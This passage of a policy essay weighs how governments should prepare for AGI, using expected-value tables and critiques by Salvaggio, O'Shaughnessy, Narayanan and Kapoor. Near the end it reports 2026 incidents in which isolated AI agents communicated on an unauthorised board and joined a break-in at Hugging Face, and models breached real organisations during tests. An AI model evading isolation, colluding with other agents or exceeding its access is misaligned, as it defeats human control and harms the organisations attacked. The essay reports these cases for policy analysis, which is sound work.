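At best, Russell's replies establish that advanced AI is possible, that a distant date is no excuse for waiting, and that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness. They don't establish how much a government should spend. To decide that, a government needs the same rule that led Hale to plan and Okafor to refuse. Under that rule, it should prepare when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss and by the share of the loss that preparation would avoid, exceeds the cost of preparing.

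Russell told Gilman that Chernobyl cost about a trillion dollars in today's money and COVID about 16 trillion. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on preparing for an AI disaster of either size, and that this would avoid 1% of the loss. The expected benefit is as follows:

| Probability of the disaster | Benefit if it costs $1 trillion | Benefit if it costs $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $16 billion |
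| 1% | $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $160 million |
| 0.01% | $1 million | $16 million |

The government breaks even at a probability of 1% for the smaller disaster and about 0.06% for the larger one. An official who thinks AI disasters are unlikely can therefore still have good reason to prepare, and the science fiction objection does not address this part of Russell's case.

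But the government would have to rely on someone's estimate of the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and its sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If informed people differed as widely about the trillion-dollar disaster, the benefit would be $2 billion on one estimate and $12 million on the other. Whether the government should prepare under the rule would then depend on whose estimate it used. The 1% figure for avoided loss is no more certain, and an error in it would change the result just as much.

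The rule is least reliable when the loss is enormous. If the disaster is human extinction and the government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and the same $100 million of preparation is worthwhile if the probability is above one in eight million. Nobody can tell a chance of one in eight million from one in eight billion, so a government that followed the rule would have to prepare for almost any story in which everybody dies, including an actual alien invasion. Russell wrote in 2014 that people need no proof of danger, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", but that standard alone would admit far too many of these stories.

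Passing the test also doesn't make AGI the top priority. Suppose there is a 20% chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID over the same period, and that $100 million of vaccine research would avoid 0.1% of the $16 trillion loss. The expected benefit is $3.2 billion (0.2 × 0.001 × $16 trillion). If the trillion-dollar AI disaster has a 2% chance, the expected benefit of preparing for it is $200 million. Both are worthwhile, but a government with only $100 million should spend it on vaccines.

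Preparation can even increase the expected loss. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a crash programme to reach AGI before China did, which its members would certainly have called preparation. Suppose such a programme has a 60% chance of reducing the loss by 1% and a 40% chance of provoking a race that increases it by 2%. On average, the programme increases the loss by 0.2%, so a higher probability of AGI makes it a worse idea.

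Guessed probabilities are more useful for deciding whether to find out more. Suppose an official can't tell whether the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is 10% or 0.01% and thinks both equally likely. A programme that would avoid 1% of the loss costs $400 million. After costs, the programme gains $600 million if the chance is 10% and loses $399 million if it is 0.01%, so going ahead now gains about $100 million on average. If the official could first learn which figure was right and go ahead only if it was 10%, the average gain would be $300 million. Finding out is therefore worth up to about $200 million.

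No study of AI could give such a clear answer, and waiting for one could be harmful if AGI came early. But a small team that tests new systems and follows the research costs far less than $200 million. JASON had recommended something similar to the Pentagon in 2017.

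## The case that policymakers now give AGI too much weight

Russell complains that governments ignore warnings about advanced AI, but other critics think governments take AGI too seriously. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes for the website Tech Policy Press, asked why policymakers acted as if AGI were imminent. He thought companies tempted politicians by promising a machine that could solve problems the politicians couldn't. He advised them to be doubly suspicious of any industry-backed proposal that treats AGI as obviously in the public interest.

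Salvaggio's evidence about policymakers is thin, because it comes mostly from one interview with a former official. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who worked on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave more examples in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). The British prime minister had spoken of the threat of superintelligent AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". These leaders were clearly listening to warnings, though they may not have believed them. Five months after Salvaggio's essay, two White House advisers publicly called the idea of imminent AGI overblown, so his complaint fits only some policymakers.

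### What researchers doubt

Salvaggio begins with the AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That result is weak evidence of when AGI might arrive. He also cites the 77% who would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. This shows what researchers want, which can differ from what they expect, since someone who fears AGI and expects it in 2030 would give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is nonsense.

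The essay's title was still a fair description of opinion in March 2025, because the AI authors surveyed a few months earlier gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. But few researchers thought AGI would never come. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024, in which 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. These figures are rough, because the survey left AGI undefined and its final sample was only about 4% of the people invited. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 could also call it inevitable. In the same survey, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, so many researchers seem to think that AGI is coming but to worry mainly about other things.

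O'Shaughnessy's own technical doubts were that the gains from more data and computing power might not last, that investors might tire of the cost, and that AI systems still invented facts and couldn't handle unfamiliar events. These doubts were sensible in 2023, but METR's measurements show that systems kept improving quickly into 2026, though that doesn't prove they will continue to improve.

Even if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the possible loss may be large enough to justify preparing, as it was for Hale. O'Shaughnessy compares judging the prospects of superintelligence with predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. The comparison is a good one, but it weakens his case, because defence ministries plan for an invasion even though nobody knows whether it will happen.

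### A goal without a definition

Salvaggio took most of his argument from *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a paper he had written with fifteen others, some of them at Google and Hugging Face. The paper describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Salvaggio rewrote the six traps for policymakers.

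| Trap | What goes wrong | Salvaggio's example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | An interview in which the meaning of AGI kept changing |
| Supercharging bad science | With a vague goal, almost any result can count as progress | The claim that AI gets "10x better every six to nine months" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a political choice as a technical one | Asking how AI could share out resources for us, when it could help us decide how to |
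| Goal lottery | Money or luck decides which goal people pursue | Researchers build on consumer data because it is easy to get |
| Generality debt | People postpone decisions and hope a general system will make them | Using more energy now and expecting AGI to solve climate change |
| Normalised exclusion | The people affected have no say in the goal | Labour unions have little input, although AGI is supposed to transform work |

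In the interview, Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, spoke with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first discussed a machine that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. By the end they were discussing systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that calculators and automatic telephone switchboards would fit the second description.

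Company executives disagree just as much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. OpenAI's public definition is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

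These differences could easily make a law ineffective. Suppose a government requires companies to report when they have built AGI. A company builds a system that can do most office jobs, but competition limits its profits to $10 billion. It would have to report the system under the public definition of AGI, but not under the one in the reported contract. The law should therefore name the specific capabilities that companies must report, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend the same kind of precision to researchers.

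But the lack of a definition doesn't make such machines less likely or prevent governments from making policy about them. Governments pass privacy laws even though people also disagree about what privacy means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note this disagreement and quote a view that it is useful because it lets the idea of privacy adapt as technology changes.

Their paper is also about whether researchers should pursue AGI, a separate question from whether governments should prepare for it. A health ministry prepares for epidemics without wanting them. The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 seem to have distinguished the two questions, since most expected AGI by 2032 but only 10% wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general and highly autonomous. Salvaggio moves from the paper's claim to a broader one about policy. His criticism is strong against officials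 who want to win a race to AGI, such as the commissioners who proposed a new Manhattan Project, but much weaker against those who want a contingency plan.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that better definitions of AGI would solve the problem. They admit that some definitions are thoughtful and that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They still want to drop the goal, partly because they prefer many specific goals to one, and partly because the term has become so exciting that people would attach their hopes and fears to it even if it were carefully defined. This is another reason for officials to describe the machine they mean instead of using the label.

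### Companies that profit from the goal

AI companies attract investment by promising AGI, and Salvaggio thinks policymakers have accepted a goal that suits investors. He adds that people who don't believe in AGI rarely choose a career building it, so the experts governments consult are largely self-selected. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, most researchers shared his concern about influence, saying that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

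People who profit from a claim can still be right. A drug company profits if regulators believe its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work, so regulators require trials. Governments can likewise ask people with no shares in an AI company to test its systems. Those who set a field's priorities can also be wrong to dismiss an idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the decades in which AI researchers neglected neural networks, the method behind today's systems, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken.

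O'Shaughnessy's example of company influence is more troubling because it doesn't depend on whether the company's claims are true. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for future systems but said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". According to O'Shaughnessy, this helped him avoid hard questions about products that people were already using, including on privacy and copyright. Altman could have benefited in this way even if he sincerely believed what he said about future AI.

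### Whether AGI distracts from present harms

O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to ask whether fear of superintelligence was taking resources from problems that AI already causes. He conceded that a government could in theory deal with both, but argued that time, money and political capital are limited. His main example was a set of voluntary promises that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so they did not hold companies responsible for the reliability of products they were already selling. The example is suggestive, but nobody knows whether the companies would have promised anything about existing products if superintelligence had never come up.

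Political scientists have tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied 10,800 people. According to a press release from Gilardi's employer, the University of Zurich, people remained aware of present threats such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs even after seeing apocalyptic warnings, and consistently gave those threats priority. Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* draw attention away from present ones.

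The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and says people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers a little evidence for this view. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to name privacy, a very ordinary concern, as their main worry (5% against 2%). These figures compare groups, so they don't show that any one person worried about both AGI and privacy. But if belief in AGI crowded out attention to present harms, the difference should go the other way.

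None of this shows what happens in a legislature. A person can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a committee can't spend the same hours on both superintelligence and copyright. A direct test would look at what committees did, for example by comparing the hours they spent on present harms before and after they took up AGI. The American defence act that created the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI also dealt with the military's use of existing AI, which is slightly reassuring.

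O'Shaughnessy's concern about who takes part is harder to answer. If AGI is a matter of national security, governments will discuss it in bodies such as the US National Security Council and the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. Civil rights groups and poorer countries don't belong to these bodies, so they would lose influence even if the fears about AGI were justified and no funding had shifted.

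### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason to stop planning around AGI that holds even if AI keeps improving. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that it will change society over decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

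"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of a new technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

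The need for safety slows progress further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, at which point a prediction is no longer useful. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn by trial and error on the road would cause too many crashes.

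Popular products can also matter less than they seem. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that people had warmed to their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. This makes their position more robust than O'Shaughnessy's but also difficult to test. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

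Critics dispute the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects arrive slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show that AI is like earlier inventions, since a slow start would be expected either way. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself in the next two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant.

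Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits come from outside the AI system. A system that redesigns itself still has to wait for the results of a drug trial, and it can't learn what a company's staff have never written down. This argument is convincing for hospitals and factories but less so for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model on its own code the day it is ready, without asking a regulator or retraining a profession.

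A more serious gap for defence officials is that the essay excludes military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. A defence minister could accept everything they say about the civilian economy and still not know whether a rival's armed forces would take two years or decades to adopt AI.

They doubt that anyone can predict AI's dangers, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one, as insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. They therefore distrust calculations like the one that led Hale to prepare, and prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. This approach, which they call resilience, includes hiring technical experts into government, requiring reports of AI failures, protecting whistleblowers and building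 early warning systems.

They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, whether by licensing developers or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, so such rules would need ever harsher enforcement. If the rules left everyone relying on two or three models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of services at once.

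Many of the resilience measures would also suit people who expect AGI soon. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast AI progress. An official might therefore be able to start on the measures both sides support without deciding which side is right.

### What the results of 2026 settled

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI was so far affecting jobs as slowly as an ordinary technology would. But he thought its dangers were abnormal, because AI gains new abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and he was open to governments stopping companies from releasing some systems.

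Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that slow adoption of AI by organisations doesn't hold attackers back, so their case on security depends on whether defenders can keep up. They think defenders can, because programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders made good use of them. They also say that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions gain only a few months.

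That essay came out before the worst incidents of the year. In August, METR published more details of the July break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

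These incidents make it hard to keep treating AI that acts outside human control as a purely hypothetical worry that distracts from real ones, because organisations had to deal with the consequences. They don't show that AGI exists or is near, since a system can be very good at hacking and poor at most other things.

The incidents are also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and that companies would have commercial reasons to do it. Two leading AI companies failed to do it in the same few months. But the known remedies are the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as giving a program access only to what it needs for its task. The failures may show that control is difficult, or that the companies neglected ordinary precautions.

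American legislators reacted quickly to the attack on Hugging Face, and Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* describes their growing interest in it. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary when it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By those standards, a law would be fairly ordinary if Congress passed it after a real attack and aimed it at the company whose agents carried out the attack.

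The other big news was a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In March 2026 the best AI system scored about 0.5%. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

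Either score counts against the view, which O'Shaughnessy held in 2023, that AI can't cope with the unfamiliar. But the 37-point gap between them supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' doubts that tests like this one do more good than harm when companies and the press chase high scores. It isn't clear which score reflects the model and which reflects the software around it. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI, so beating one such test doesn't meet his standard.

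Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that people are already nearly as persuasive as it is possible to be. It doesn't refute their prediction about persuasion, because they had said in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

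Evidence on adoption still favours the sceptics. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%. By late 2026, AI had advanced faster than many sceptics expected, but companies were still slow to profit from it. The AI Futures Project could accept both findings, because it expects the large jump to come later.

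### The cost of each mistake

If governments plan around AGI and it doesn't arrive, their policies could do harm beyond the money wasted on planning. O'Shaughnessy feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would push the United States to limit China's access to computer chips more harshly, which could worsen conflict between the two countries. Requiring licences for AI would make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. A government that expects AGI to solve climate change may also put off cheaper measures that would have worked.

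Some of these mistakes are easier to undo than others. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some of it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand government surveillance. They worry that each new technology will give governments a reason to keep emergency powers permanently.

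If governments ignore AGI and it does arrive, they may have only months to improvise a response. They couldn't quickly hire people who understand the systems, repair old software in hospitals and power grids, or agree on rules with a rival they had never spoken to about AI. Officials would then probably resort to the emergency powers that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now will be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

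A made-up example shows how much a government can decide without knowing how likely AGI is. The figures are gains and losses in billions of dollars.

| Policy | AI stays normal | AGI arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore AGI | 0 | −100 |
| Protect hospitals, power grids and software | +5 | −70 |
| Let only a few licensed companies build advanced AI | −20 | −40 |

Protection is better than ignoring AGI in both columns, so a government can choose between those two without estimating the chance of AGI. Choosing between protection and licensing does require an estimate, because protection is better by 25 if AI stays normal and worse by 30 if AGI arrives. Licensing is better only when the chance of AGI is above 25 / (25 + 30), or about 45%.

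Officials who want the more drastic policy therefore have to defend a probability of AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can defend one well. But their argument also requires the licensing figure in the last column to be too low. They think restrictions would leave society more exposed, because everyone would depend on a few models and fewer researchers could study them. If the loss under licensing were 75 instead of 40, protection would be better in both columns, and the choice would no longer depend on the probability of AGI.
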